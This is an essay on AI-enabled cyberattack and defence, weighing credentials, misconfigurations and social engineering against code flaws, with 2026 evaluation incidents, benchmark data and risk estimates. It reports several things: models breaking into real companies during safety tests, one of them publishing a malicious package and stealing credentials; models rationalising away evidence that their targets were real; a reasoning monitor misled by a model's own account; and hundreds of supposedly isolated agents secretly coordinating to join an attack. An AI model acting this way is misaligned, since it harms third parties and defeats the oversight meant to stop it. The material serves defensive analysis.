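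Greater capability arguably helps an attacker more in deceiving people than on any other route. Buterin's constant ratio between leader and defender holds only if the defender keeps improving too, and a clerk who answers the phone doesn't improve with each new model. The leader's advantage over the clerk would therefore grow as e^(gt), without limit. AI defenders nearly as capable as the leader help only if they intervene between the caller and the clerk.

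This assumes that persuasion keeps improving along with general capability, which is doubtful. In Hackenburg's experiments, world-class debaters moved opinions only 3.6 points further than random members of the public, and coaching didn't significantly improve them. Greater skill may add little persuasion for a given number of words. Mass phishing also leaves little room for improvement, since an email about holidays already fools nearly a third of a hospital's staff.

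More important, some defences don't depend on how persuasive the attacker is. However convincing the attacker is, a passkey won't work on a fake site, and the phone number in the employee's record stays the same. A stronger AI would have to get around these defences by persuading someone with the power to make an exception, or by becoming a trusted insider as Jia Tan did. I think capability matters most here, because these approaches take research, patience and a good understanding of one particular person.

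### Taking the decision away from the person on the phone

A defender's AI can see only some of this deception. It can read the company's email and listen to calls on the company's lines, but it can't hear calls on a private mobile. There is also little for it to detect in a helpful stranger's first two years of work.

It also can't impose the remedies. Managers have to require a call-back before any reset, allow only approved applications to connect to work accounts, and decide who may grant exceptions. Software can then enforce most of these rules without relying on anyone's judgement during a call. An AI somewhat weaker than the attacker can enforce them well, because checking a caller against a record doesn't require out-arguing the caller.

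A more capable attacker therefore gains a lot where one person's approval is enough to grant access, and much less where the system requires more than that. Companies can reduce the number of people who can grant access alone. Volunteer projects will find this harder, because many have only one maintainer, who has never met most of the contributors and has no employer to verify their identities.

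## What AI attackers have used to get in

Verizon's and Mandiant's counts cover human intruders and end in 2025. In 2026, AI models broke into real companies' systems that no one had told them to attack, and criminals used AI models to break into others. There are few such cases, and some of the accounts give little detail, but these cases are the most direct evidence of which routes an AI takes.

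### Break-ins during safety tests

Before releasing a model, AI companies test how well it can hack. One common test is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a machine on a closed practice network and retrieve a piece of secret information, the "flag". On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its security tests had got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. This prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that models broke into three real organisations over six of those runs.

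Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the practice machines connected. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the tests, had noticed. The models also ran without the filters that block hacking in the released versions.

In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and reported no other case as serious as that one. Meta had disclosed a break-in during August, and Google confirmed three in September. Irregular, which had run those tests too, said the breaches were all part of the same issue, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*.

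| Developer and model | How the model got in | Kind of weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Probably weak passwords or pages that asked for no login | Credentials, settings or code |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | Malicious package that outside systems installed, then credentials from one of them | Trust in a public supplier, then credentials |
| Anthropic, internal research model | Credentials on an exposed debug page, and SQL injection | Misconfiguration and code flaw |
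| Anthropic, early Claude Opus 4.6 | First step unknown, then a stored password | Unknown, then credentials |
| Google, Gemini (one company) | Guessed password | Credentials |
| Google, Gemini (two companies) | Logins in public online repositories | Credentials |
| Meta, unnamed model | Unspecified "security vulnerability" | Unknown |
| OpenAI, several models | Zero-day used on the way to Hugging Face | Code flaw, possibly with others |

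At least six of these nine break-ins involved credentials, and at least two involved a code flaw. The Mythos 5 agent that pressed an open-source maintainer to accept its code is not in the table because the maintainer refused.

### What happened at each victim

Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. In four runs it had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company on the internet and attacked that instead. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. According to Anthropic's September account, it also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

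Anthropic doesn't say exactly how Opus 4.7 got in. It writes that the models in its July cases used "basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords and unauthenticated endpoints", and it describes the other two cases separately, so Opus 4.7 probably used at least some of these techniques. An unauthenticated endpoint is a server address that answers requests without requiring a login. Sometimes an administrator has switched the login off, and sometimes a programmer forgot to write the check. A code scanner could find a forgotten check but would often miss a login that was switched off, so it isn't clear whether scanning would have protected this company.

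Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. The package was available for about an hour before PyPI's automatic checks removed it, and in that time 15 systems downloaded and ran it. One of them belonged to a security company that automatically installs new packages to check them for malware. The package sent that company's credentials back to the model, which used them to get further into the company's systems. The model got in through a tool for detecting malicious code, which was installing packages as its owner intended.

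The internal research model couldn't reach its intended target either. It scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's web application. It read credentials from a debug page, which shows developers a program's internal details, and used SQL injection. Code scanners have looked for SQL injection for years, so a scan would probably have found that flaw, but the credentials alone might have been enough to get in.

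SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally disabled its own target and tried to abandon the exercise, but a fault in the test kept it from stopping. The model got into an outside system, found a password stored there and used it to become an administrator. This resembles many human intrusions in Verizon's data, where credentials matter more once attackers are inside than for getting in.

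In one of three cases, Gemini also had a target that shared its name with a real company, and it guessed a password to get into the real company's system. In the other two cases, it searched the web for the target company's name and found other companies' credentials in public repositories. The credentials still worked, as leaked credentials often do for years. The model stopped in all three cases, according to a Google executive quoted in The Business Times. But Google at first decided not to publish the cases and confirmed them only after the Wall Street Journal asked about them, according to Gulf News' *Password guessing, leaked logins let Google AI breach unintended targets*. Other developers may have similar cases that they have not disclosed.

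Meta's case adds little because the reports do not make clear whether its model used a code flaw. Fortune (2026) reported that the model exploited a security vulnerability, but journalists use that phrase for bad settings as well as for code flaws. Huo (2026), reporting for the American broadcaster NPR, called Meta's statement brief and vague. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) confirms that OpenAI's models used a previously unknown flaw, but neither Reuters nor Anthropic describes the weakness that let those models into Hugging Face itself.

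### Whether the models knew the targets were real

In July Anthropic wrote that its models had attacked real systems because they mistook them for part of the exercise. In September it partly withdrew that explanation. It now thinks the models tended to explain away evidence that would have stopped them, and that it had relied too much on the models' written reasoning.

The strongest evidence comes from re-running Mythos 5 from points in the middle of its attack. When Anthropic's researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the record left no doubt that they were real. In a simulated copy of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. These rates may not carry over to real targets,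 because the models stated in every run, this time correctly, that they were in a simulation.

Anthropic found that the models kept to the exercise, worked alone and never tried to hide evidence, so they were not the rogue AI in the optimistic argument. An AI that wanted to stay hidden might avoid scanning 9,000 targets, since that much traffic is easy to notice. Even so, Anthropic reached two of the victims in the July cases, and neither had detected the intrusion.

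Anthropic also checked whether its current monitoring would have caught the three cases from July. Its live blocking tools would have caught them, but a separate monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and no real harm was being done. An AI defender that relies on the attacker's own account can evidently be misled by it, as a help-desk clerk can be misled by a caller.

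### Criminals with AI help

In early 2026 a Russian-speaking criminal or small group used at least two commercial language models to break into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. These devices control traffic between a company's network and the internet. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) reports no sign that the attacker exploited any flaw in the firewalls. Their owners had left the management pages open to the internet and protected them with weak or reused passwords and no second factor. The attacker then used the firewalls' settings files to get more credentials and learn the layout of the networks behind them.

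Trying common passwords on a login page doesn't require AI. The language models mainly helped afterwards, by writing tools, sorting the stolen files and planning further steps. AWS judges that this let someone of low to medium skill operate on a scale that would once have needed a much larger and more capable team.

AWS knows this much because the attacker kept unencrypted plans and notes on a publicly accessible server. The notes show that the attacker repeatedly failed to exploit known code flaws inside victims' networks, often because the owners had installed the patch or closed the connection the attack needed. The attacker then usually moved on to an easier victim. This is good evidence that ordinary patching works against an unskilled attacker with an AI assistant. But such attackers are the easiest to catch, and a more careful one would not have left the notes publicly accessible.

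Brucato and Clark, who work for the cloud security company Sysdig, describe a faster intrusion in *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (2026). In November 2025, someone found working credentials in public storage buckets and used them to enter a company's AWS account. The credentials let the intruder replace the code of an existing program that ran under a role with administrator rights. The path from the hospital's deploy role to its statistics program is of the same kind. Both the buckets and the permissions were misconfigured, and the intruder needed no code flaw for either step.

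Brucato and Clark infer the use of AI from the intruder's scripts, which referred to a code repository that doesn't exist, and from the account numbers the intruder tried, which looked made up. A person with prepared scripts could have been just as fast, but would have had less reason to invent a repository. Sysdig sells tools for detecting such attacks, so it gains from alarming reports, but these details are specific enough to be fairly convincing.

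The eight minutes matter whether or not AI was responsible. The thieves in the Drift case used the stolen tokens for at least ten days, so people had time to notice and confer. If a manager has to approve every key cancellation, an intruder this fast will have administrator access before the manager has read the request.

### The 32-step practice network

The break-ins happened by accident, so nobody controlled how hard the targets were. AISI has a more controlled test, a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines in four sections. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The attacker starts with access to the network, so the test measures what a model can do once inside, not how it would get in.

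AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the first complete attack by any model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* also covers a later version of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports July 2026 tests of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

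| Model | Complete attacks in 10 attempts | Average steps, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | – |
| GLM-5.2 | – | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 | 17 |
| Leading US models, July 2026 | 6 and 7 | 28.5 |

A dash marks a missing figure. With only ten attempts each, the difference between three and six complete attacks could be chance, but the rise in average steps is less likely to be.

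The path combines routes that earlier sections treated separately. TechInformed lists the stages in order: exploring the network, exploiting web applications, stealing credentials, moving between machines, analysing compiled programs, attacking the software that controls the intruder's tools, compromising the system that builds and releases software, and taking the data. It gives no count of how many of the 32 steps need a code flaw and how many need a credential or permission. The stages follow largely in sequence, so a model that can do only one kind of step can't finish. The designers chose the route, so the test can't show which kind of step a model would choose on its own.

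Kimi K3's results show that a model can take over a small, poorly defended network without being able to write the most difficult kind of exploit. The agencies also asked models to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The best models gained full control of the program in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. On the practice network, though, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once and got through about half the steps on average, which is less than half the work because later steps are harder.

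The results also give a rough idea of how far a near-peer defender might trail. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download and run it. In July it reached about the same average step as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, so on this test it was about five months behind. In February AISI estimated that the length of hacking task leading models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take, had been doubling every 4.7 months. In Buterin's formula, that makes the growth rate *g* equal to ln 2 / 4.7, or about 0.15 a month. A delay *d* of five months then gives the leader an advantage of

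e^(gd) = 2^(5/4.7) ≈ 2.1

A defender using such a model would handle tasks about half as long as the leader's. That gap is manageable, but the estimate combines two different tests and assumes steady growth. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above AISI's trend, and AISI can't yet tell whether growth has sped up. If it has, a five-month lag would mean a larger gap.

AISI also warns that the practice network is easier to attack than a real one, because nobody is defending it and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore says it can't be sure that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

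### Why the models took simple routes

Mythos Preview produced 181 working Firefox exploits in the trial by Carlini and colleagues. Mythos 5, a later model in the same series, got into a security company with a malicious package and the company's own credentials. The internal research model, which Anthropic rates as roughly equal to Mythos 5, used a debug page and a well-known coding mistake. These cases suggest that even a model very good at finding obscure flaws will use an easier way in when one works.

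The nine break-ins are limited evidence for this. Eight of them come from tests run by one company. Opus 4.7 and Gemini each attacked a real company that had the same name as a fictional one, and neither developer has named the victim, so both models may have attacked the same company. Capture-the-flag exercises also often include weak passwords and forgotten pages on purpose, so a model that has practised on many of them may have learned to try these first.

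The victims weren't typical either. The research model scanned thousands of systems and broke into one, which was presumably among the weakest. Gemini got into two companies' systems only because it happened to find their credentials. The developers don't say how many real systems their models attacked without success, so we can't calculate how often the simple routes fail. We can't use the 141,006 runs for this, because in most of them the model presumably had no reason to attack anyone outside the exercise.

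The one or two companies attacked because of their names are more informative, since the models hadn't picked them for being weak. Simple methods were apparently enough to get in. But an ordinary company whose name happens to appear in a test is probably much less well protected than a power grid or an AI laboratory.

Most of what the public knows about these cases comes from the developers, and "basic techniques" sounds less alarming than advanced ones. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. METR gets access to transcripts and staff for at least eight weeks. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that, under a wider arrangement announced on 15 October, six METR employees can use Anthropic's internal systems and publish on incidents without its prior approval. METR's findings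 could settle how Opus 4.7 got in and how many attacks failed.

METR (2026) also reports that attackers stole one of its own keys in March and used up a substantial amount of credit for AI models. In May, others tried and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by accident. METR doesn't say whether the attackers used AI, but they too tried to exploit a key and a misconfiguration.

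Two cases hint at what happens when the simple routes are closed. The criminal in AWS's report gave up on well-protected networks and went elsewhere. OpenAI's models, in an environment that was meant to be sealed, exploited a zero-day. If the difference is due to skill, strong passwords and careful settings will keep out weak attackers but push a strong AI towards code flaws. AI code scanning would then matter most for organisations that have already closed the other routes.

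AISI plans to build practice networks with active monitoring and defenders who respond. The most useful comparison would give the same model two copies of one network, with the leaked credentials, open pages and excessive permissions removed from the second. If the model got into both equally often, that would mean it had not needed the simple routes it took in 2026, and closing them would do little to keep it out.

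## Using AI to defend running systems as well as code

Defenders can use AI on running systems as well as on source code. A model that can find flaws in a program can also try default passwords on a hospital's equipment, look for storage that anyone can open, and search login records for signs of an intruder. This is the best reply that optimists such as Buterin can make. The models that broke into companies by accident in 2026 mostly used simple methods. A defending AI almost as capable as the attacker can try the same methods on its owner's systems first, with a map of the network and permission to look everywhere.

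Such a defence has six steps:

| Step | Access the AI needs | How a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| List every system and account | Read access to networks, cloud accounts and staff records | Often not until someone breaks in through a machine missing from the list |
| Test them as an attacker would | A network connection and an ordinary user's login | False alarms, locked accounts or crashed services, while missed weaknesses stay hidden |
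| Rank the paths found | Test results and knowledge of what each system is for | Staff fix trivial problems while a serious one waits |
| Fix | Power to change settings, passwords and software | A service stops working |
| Watch for entry | Read access to logs, email and device records | Too many alerts, or an intruder nobody notices |
| Contain the intruder | Power to block accounts and disconnect machines | Staff can't do their jobs |

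AI agents can already do much of the listing, because it mostly means running standard scanning tools and reading the results. But a scan finds only machines that respond at the addresses it covers, so it can miss a forgotten cloud account or a supplier's access token. There is better evidence that AI agents can do the testing.

### Ten professionals and several AI agents on one network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a penetration test, or authorised attempt to break in, on the computer science networks of a large research university. The networks had about 8,000 machines in daily use. Ten professionals worked for up to ten hours each. The AI agents started from the same point as the professionals, a virtual machine loaded with attack tools.

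The researchers also built their own agent, ARTEMIS, in which one model directs others to probe several machines at once. A separate module tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. One version ran on GPT-5, and the other on a mixture of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Findings scored higher if the weakness could do more harm or took more skill to find and exploit.

| Tester | Rank out of 15 | Findings submitted | Valid | Cost per hour |
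|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 1 | 13 | 100% | about $60 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 2 | 11 | 82% | $59 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 7 | 11 | 55% | $18 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 11 | 7 | 57% | – |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 7 | 57% | – |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 15 | 5 | 80% | – |

A dash marks a missing figure. The $60 is a general estimate for professionals, not what the study paid.

The version of ARTEMIS that beat nine of the ten professionals cost about as much as a professional. The $18-an-hour version beat five, though summaries of the study can easily give the impression that it beat nine. Both versions also raised more false alarms than the professionals. Eight of the professionals submitted nothing invalid, while ARTEMIS sometimes reported that a default password had worked when the site had only sent it back to the login page.

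Of the nine valid findings from the mixed-model version, seven concerned systems that anyone could open or that still had default passwords. They included a staff and student directory, a shared folder that anyone could write to, and the controller for a set of smart lights. The other two mainly concerned weaknesses in software, one of which was in software that needed updating. The professionals found similar problems. Eight of them found a Windows machine that anyone could control through a remote-access device, and six found a default password on Dell server controllers. The university already required monthly vulnerability scans, but these weaknesses remained.

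So AI can find the kinds of weakness that source code scanning misses. ARTEMIS overlooked the Windows machine because it worked by typed commands and struggled with the graphical page, but it found an older Dell controller that the professionals had given up on when their browsers would not load its page. The researchers later gave the GPT-5 version hints about four weaknesses it had missed, and it found each at least once. Apparently it had missed them more because it did not tend to look for them than because it could not exploit them.

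The testers' findings overlapped little, which is less encouraging for defenders. The ten professionals found 49 different weaknesses, but none found more than 13, and most weaknesses appeared in only one or two people's reports. An attacker might therefore find something that a single test missed. A defender can repeat the test with different models, which is much easier than hiring ten professionals. The simplest ways in were also the ones that most testers found.

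The study measured how well the testers found weaknesses, but not whether they could get in unnoticed. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and each agent's score comes from a single trial.

Two other agents, Claude Code and MAPTA, refused the task. ARTEMIS got the same underlying models to do it, so such refusals may hinder honest defenders without stopping determined attackers.

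### From one account to a whole company network

Some penetration tests start inside the network, on the assumption that an attacker will eventually get in. Happe and Cito (2025), in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, ran this kind of test on a simulated company network called Game of Active Directory. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions, and it manages accounts and machines in groups called domains. The practice network has three domains, five servers, simulated users and many deliberate weaknesses.

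One OpenAI model, o1, planned the attack, and another, GPT-4o, carried it out. Although 36% of its commands were invalid, the agent took over between one and three accounts in each of six two-hour runs, and five different accounts in all. The average cost was about $17 per account.

It guessed passwords such as "Winter2022", cracked password data it had captured, and found a working password in a script in a shared folder. These methods had little to do with code flaws. Happe and Cito point out that conventional scanners don't read ordinary files for passwords and then try them elsewhere. At the hospital, an AI tester might therefore find the administrator's spreadsheet.

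Results on the same practice network have improved greatly. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) reports that an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 took over all three domains in 134 minutes. The researchers were testing their own tool. Public guides to the practice network also exist, so a newer model may have learned some of the network's weaknesses in training. Happe and Cito had looked for signs of this in their own logs and found none.

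The tool's safety rules were also triggered 23 times. They blocked actions such as guessing passwords in a way that would have locked accounts, copying password data without authorisation, and scanning outside the agreed area. Without such rules, an AI tester on a live network could lock doctors out of their accounts.

Other sources suggest rapid progress. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) cites a 16- to 25-fold rise in the success rate of Happe and Cito's tool, and notes that AWS began selling an AI penetration-testing service in March 2026. It is harder to tell how much of the progress comes from better models and how much from the software around them. Happe and Cito released a simple 630-line version of their tool in *Cochise* (2026) so that researchers could separate the two.

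In the university study, GPT-5 came seventh when run in ARTEMIS, eleventh in Codex and last in CyAgent, which suggests that the surrounding software matters a lot. A near-peer defender might therefore make up for a somewhat weaker model with better tools and knowledge of its own network. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes a team of small models that succeeded in 87.5% of attempts to gain higher permissions on one operating system. The survey also finds that more research systems target such narrow tasks, which are easy to score, than whole company networks. Attackers can improve their tools too, and ARTEMIS is free for anyone to use.

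### Ranking and repairing what the tests find

A long list of weaknesses is useful only if the owner knows which to fix first. The mixed-model version of ARTEMIS gave five of its nine valid findings the same severity as the researchers did. Its ratings for the others differed. For example, it rated an open room-temperature monitor as a serious problem, but the researchers rated it low. People made such mistakes too. One professional labelled a directory that exposed 27,000 users as informational, but the researchers rated it critical.

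Ranking depends on what a system is for and what an intruder could reach from it. A permission graph can show what an intruder could reach, and the policy checkers that Amazon uses can answer some questions exactly. Someone still has to tell the AI what each system is for, such as that one old server runs a hospital's ventilator alarms and another holds last year's rota.

The university's IT staff worked with the researchers to fix every weakness before the study was published. The repairs varied greatly in difficulty. On the researchers' scale, changing a default password scored 1 and dealing with outdated Dell management software scored 7.

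AI can help administrators make such changes, at least to login rules. Microsoft sells an agent that advises on which logins to allow and when to ask for further proof of identity. Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, randomly assigned 162 administrators to work with or without it. The agent raised accuracy by 48% and cut task time by 43%, and it helped most with harder tasks, such as finding gaps in existing rules. The researchers work for Microsoft, and they measured performance on set tasks rather than how many break-ins the better rules prevented.

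One of those tasks was planning a gradual rollout, in which a new rule applies to a few users first. If the rule is wrong, only those users lose access. Owners may be more willing to let an AI make changes this way than to let it change every account at once.

### Catching an intruder who is already inside

A defence can still succeed with some routes open if it finds intruders before they do much damage. Mandiant describes a company that suffered two intrusions of the same kind with very different results. In one, a malicious advert led an employee to a doctored copy of a popular remote-login program. The group behind the advert passed its access to a gang that stole a large amount of customer data and deployed ransomware.

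While Mandiant was helping the company recover, someone at the company ran another doctored program, and the same group passed this foothold to a different gang. The way in was still open, and the new gang moved between machines and created accounts. This time the staff were on high alert, and the security team removed the gang within two hours.

Most victims take much longer. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, intruders were inside for a median of 14 days before anyone detected them, up from 11 days in 2024. The median was 9 days when the victim found the intrusion itself and 25 when an outsider, such as the police or a security company, reported it. Victims found 52% of the intrusions themselves, up from 43%. In 14% of cases they learned from the intruder, often through a ransom note.

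The median time to detect espionage was 122 days, and all these figures leave out intruders nobody has found. Some monitoring software can't run on network equipment. Mandiant also describes spies who copied a company's virtual servers and took credentials from the copies while they were switched off, which set off no alarms on the servers. An AI that reads only the logs it receives would miss this too.

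Fourteen days is plenty of time to steal data, and detecting the theft afterwards doesn't recover the data. Early detection helps more against an attacker that needs lasting control of a network. An AI that wanted to run a power grid, for example, would have to stay hidden or resist removal.

Mandiant also reports a median of 22 seconds between an intruder's first access and a second group's, down from more than eight hours in 2022. This figure covers only cases in which one group hands a foothold to another. Often the first group's malware automatically installs the second group's, so a person is not necessarily exploring the network 22 seconds after entry. In one case the hand-over took about 70 minutes, and the gang that received the foothold waited another 45 minutes before starting work. This gave the defenders almost two hours to respond, but an AI attacker would not need to wait.

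### What AI monitoring has been shown to change

Large organisations often have a security operations centre, where analysts read alerts and decide which ones show a real intrusion. Most alerts are harmless. Mandiant warns that the volume wears analysts down, and that they sometimes close alerts in bulk without examining them.

Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) spent 14 months in a university's centre and built an AI assistant for its analysts, which they describe in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*. When an alert arrives, the assistant looks up whether the outside address is known to be malicious, which machine contacted it and who uses that machine, then drafts a report with the evidence. It can read the centre's records but can't change them, and a person closes every case.

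Analysts used the assistant for the last four months, and in more than 90% of cases they reused its output in their final reports. Banstola and colleagues estimate that it cut the time its heaviest users spent on each case by 30–50%. This estimate is uncertain because it compares measured times with the analysts' recollection of how long the work used to take. Analysts also chose whether to use the assistant, so the heaviest users were probably those it suited best.

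Microsoft has run a randomised trial of an agent that sorts suspicious emails reported by employees. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) found that analysts with the agent identified up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as analysts without it. The accuracy of their verdicts improved by 77%, and they didn't automatically accept the agent's verdict when it classed an email as malicious. As with the login-rules trial, Microsoft was testing its own product.

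*SIR-Bench* (2026) tested an agent working on its own, which caught 97.1% of 475 real incidents and dismissed 73.4% of 319 false alarms. The paper compares these rates with 85–90% and 70–80% for typical analysts, but those ranges come from general experience, not from the same cases.

These numbers look less good in an ordinary week, when real intrusions are rare. Suppose that 1 alert in 100 is real and the agent performs as well as in the test. Out of 10,000 alerts, it would pass on:

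- 100 × 0.971 ≈ 97 real intrusions
- 9,900 × 0.266 ≈ 2,600 false alarms

This helps an analyst greatly by removing nearly three-quarters of the reading. But an agent that automatically disconnected every suspicious account would cut off about 27 innocent users for each intruder. A clever attacker would also try to look like a harmless case, so its chance of being missed is probably higher than the 2.9% in the test.

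Containment therefore means choosing between speed and caution. Waiting for approval would be too slow against an intruder like the one in Sysdig's eight-minute case. But Mandiant has seen victims disconnect their own login systems to stop ransomware spreading, which also shuts down the business.

A sensible compromise is to let the AI take small, reversible steps immediately. It could end a suspicious session and make the user log in again with a passkey, which would delay 27 innocent users by a minute each. Disconnecting every computer on a ward would still need a person's approval. This compromise is weakest against an attacker fast enough to do serious harm before that person answers.

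### The defending agent's own credentials

An assistant that only reads records can do limited harm by mistake, although an intruder who controls it can read them too. An agent that repairs systems and blocks intruders needs much more power, which anyone who takes it over also gets. Mythos 5 got into a security company through the company's malware-checking tool, and the stolen Drift tokens belonged to an AI agent, although that agent was used for sales, not defense.

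Intruders have started using AI tools that they find on victims' machines. Mandiant investigated malware called QUIETVAULT, which checks whether a machine has an AI command-line tool. If it finds one, it gives the tool a prewritten instruction to search for configuration files, and then tries to steal access tokens for code-hosting services. These tools were not defending agents, which would probably have access to more.

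A defending agent also has to read material that attackers write, such as emails, web pages and log entries, and this material can contain hidden instructions. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* reports a 2026 survey by 1Password of 1,000 security and engineering staff at large American firms. Among the developers, 47% had seen an agent do something unintended after following instructions buried in such material. At about four in ten organisations, agents could reach data that nobody had approved for them.

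The survey also found that 33% of developers who use agents knew of a breach or security incident at their company tied to machine accounts with too many permissions. Machine accounts include those used by ordinary scripts, so we can't attribute all of these incidents to AI agents. Respondents also described agents of every kind, not only defensive ones. 1Password sells tools for managing credentials.

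Arrakis Security, which sells protection for AI agents, examined thousands of agents in its customers' systems. According to Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*, about 76% of the enabled agents had not run for 60 days but still had their access. Some may run only once a quarter. The article also reports that 22.9% had at least one insecure trigger, and some of these triggers let anyone who knew a web address start the agent. About 19%, possibly including some of the same agents, used keys that never expire.

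An owner can reduce these risks by using separate agents for monitoring and repair. The monitoring agent needs no permission to change anything, and the repair agent can have short-lived keys to one system at a time. Banstola and colleagues also limited their assistant to a fixed set of functions, so hidden instructions couldn't make it do anything else.

The optimistic argument also assumes that the defending AIs stay loyal. In July's attack on Hugging Face, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Some expressed ethical concerns but took part anyway. The agents were being tested as attackers, so this is limited evidence about how defenders would behave. But an organisation that gives many copies of one model the power to change its systems has to consider that the copies might all fail together.

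### Organisations without a defender

The university in the ARTEMIS study had security staff who could check and fix the findings. The centre that Banstola and colleagues studied had 10 to 20 student analysts, two full-time analysts and two managers. A small hospital may have one person who looks after everything from printers to patient records, and that person would struggle to check and fix 49 weaknesses.

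Cost is another obstacle. In *PentestChain*, Dunsin (2026) argues that the fees for leading models make continuous testing unaffordable for the organisations that need it most, and proposes a system built around free models. Running ARTEMIS's cheaper version continuously, at $18.21 an hour, would cost about $160,000 a year. Prices may fall, and a small organisation wouldn't need that much testing, but it would still have to pay someone to act on the results.

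Large organisations can't ignore this gap, because they depend on smaller ones. Mandiant describes spies who broke into an online software provider and used its access to get into an American government body. An attacker that can't break into the best-defended network directly may still get in through a supplier that has no AI defender.

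## Estimating how much entry the defenders deny

Nobody has measured how much entry AI defenders would deny by concentrating on code, but a rough estimate can show which assumptions matter most. The shares of break-ins that start with a code flaw come from Verizon and Mandiant, and the other inputs are illustrative guesses.

### Intruders who keep to one route

Suppose scanning and patching stop 90% of the intrusions that would have begun with a code flaw, and the blocked intruders give up. In Verizon's count, 31% of breaches began that way, so the defenders would prevent 0.31 × 0.90 ≈ 28% of all breaches. In Mandiant's cloud cases the share is 6%, so they would prevent about 5% of those.

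| Illustrative assumption | All breaches | Cloud cases |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders stop 90% of code-flaw intrusions, and nobody switches route | 28% | 5% |
| Half of the intruders they stop get in another way | 14% | 3% |
| Half of the owners also install the fix too late | 7% | 1% |

Preventing 28% of breaches would be a large benefit, about 6,000 fewer in a collection the size of Verizon's. The true figure could be higher. If Verizon's "everything else" category holds breaches that nobody could classify, code flaws might account for 47% of the total, and defenders would prevent 42%. But the estimate falls quickly if some intruders switch methods or some owners are slow to act.

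This method suits criminals who are content with any victim. It doesn't suit an attacker that wants one particular hospital and will keep trying.

### An attacker who tries every route

Let p₁ be the chance that an attacker gets a foothold at the hospital through a code flaw at some point in its campaign. Let p₂, p₃ and p₄ be the chances for credentials, settings and people. If the routes are independent, the attacker stays out only if all four fail, so its chance of at least one foothold is

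P = 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ)

where Π means multiplying the terms for all the routes together.

| Illustrative case | Code | Credentials | Settings | People | Chance of a foothold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All routes fairly open | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 85% |
| Code nearly closed | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 72% |
| Everything but code nearly closed | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 57% |
| All four nearly closed | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 19% |

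Cutting the code route by nine-tenths lowers the attacker's chance of getting in by only 13 percentage points, and removing every code flaw would still leave it at 71%. Code scanning helps most when the other three routes have already been dealt with. At a hospital that has done so, the same nine-tenths cut lowers the attacker's chance by nearly 40 points.

A 19% chance of a foothold at one target is still high if the attacker can try many. Across 20 independent targets, each with four routes that have a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one foothold is 1 − 0.95⁸⁰ ≈ 98%. To have a 90% chance of keeping the attacker out of all 20, the defenders would have to reduce the chance of success to about 1 in 760 for every route at every target.

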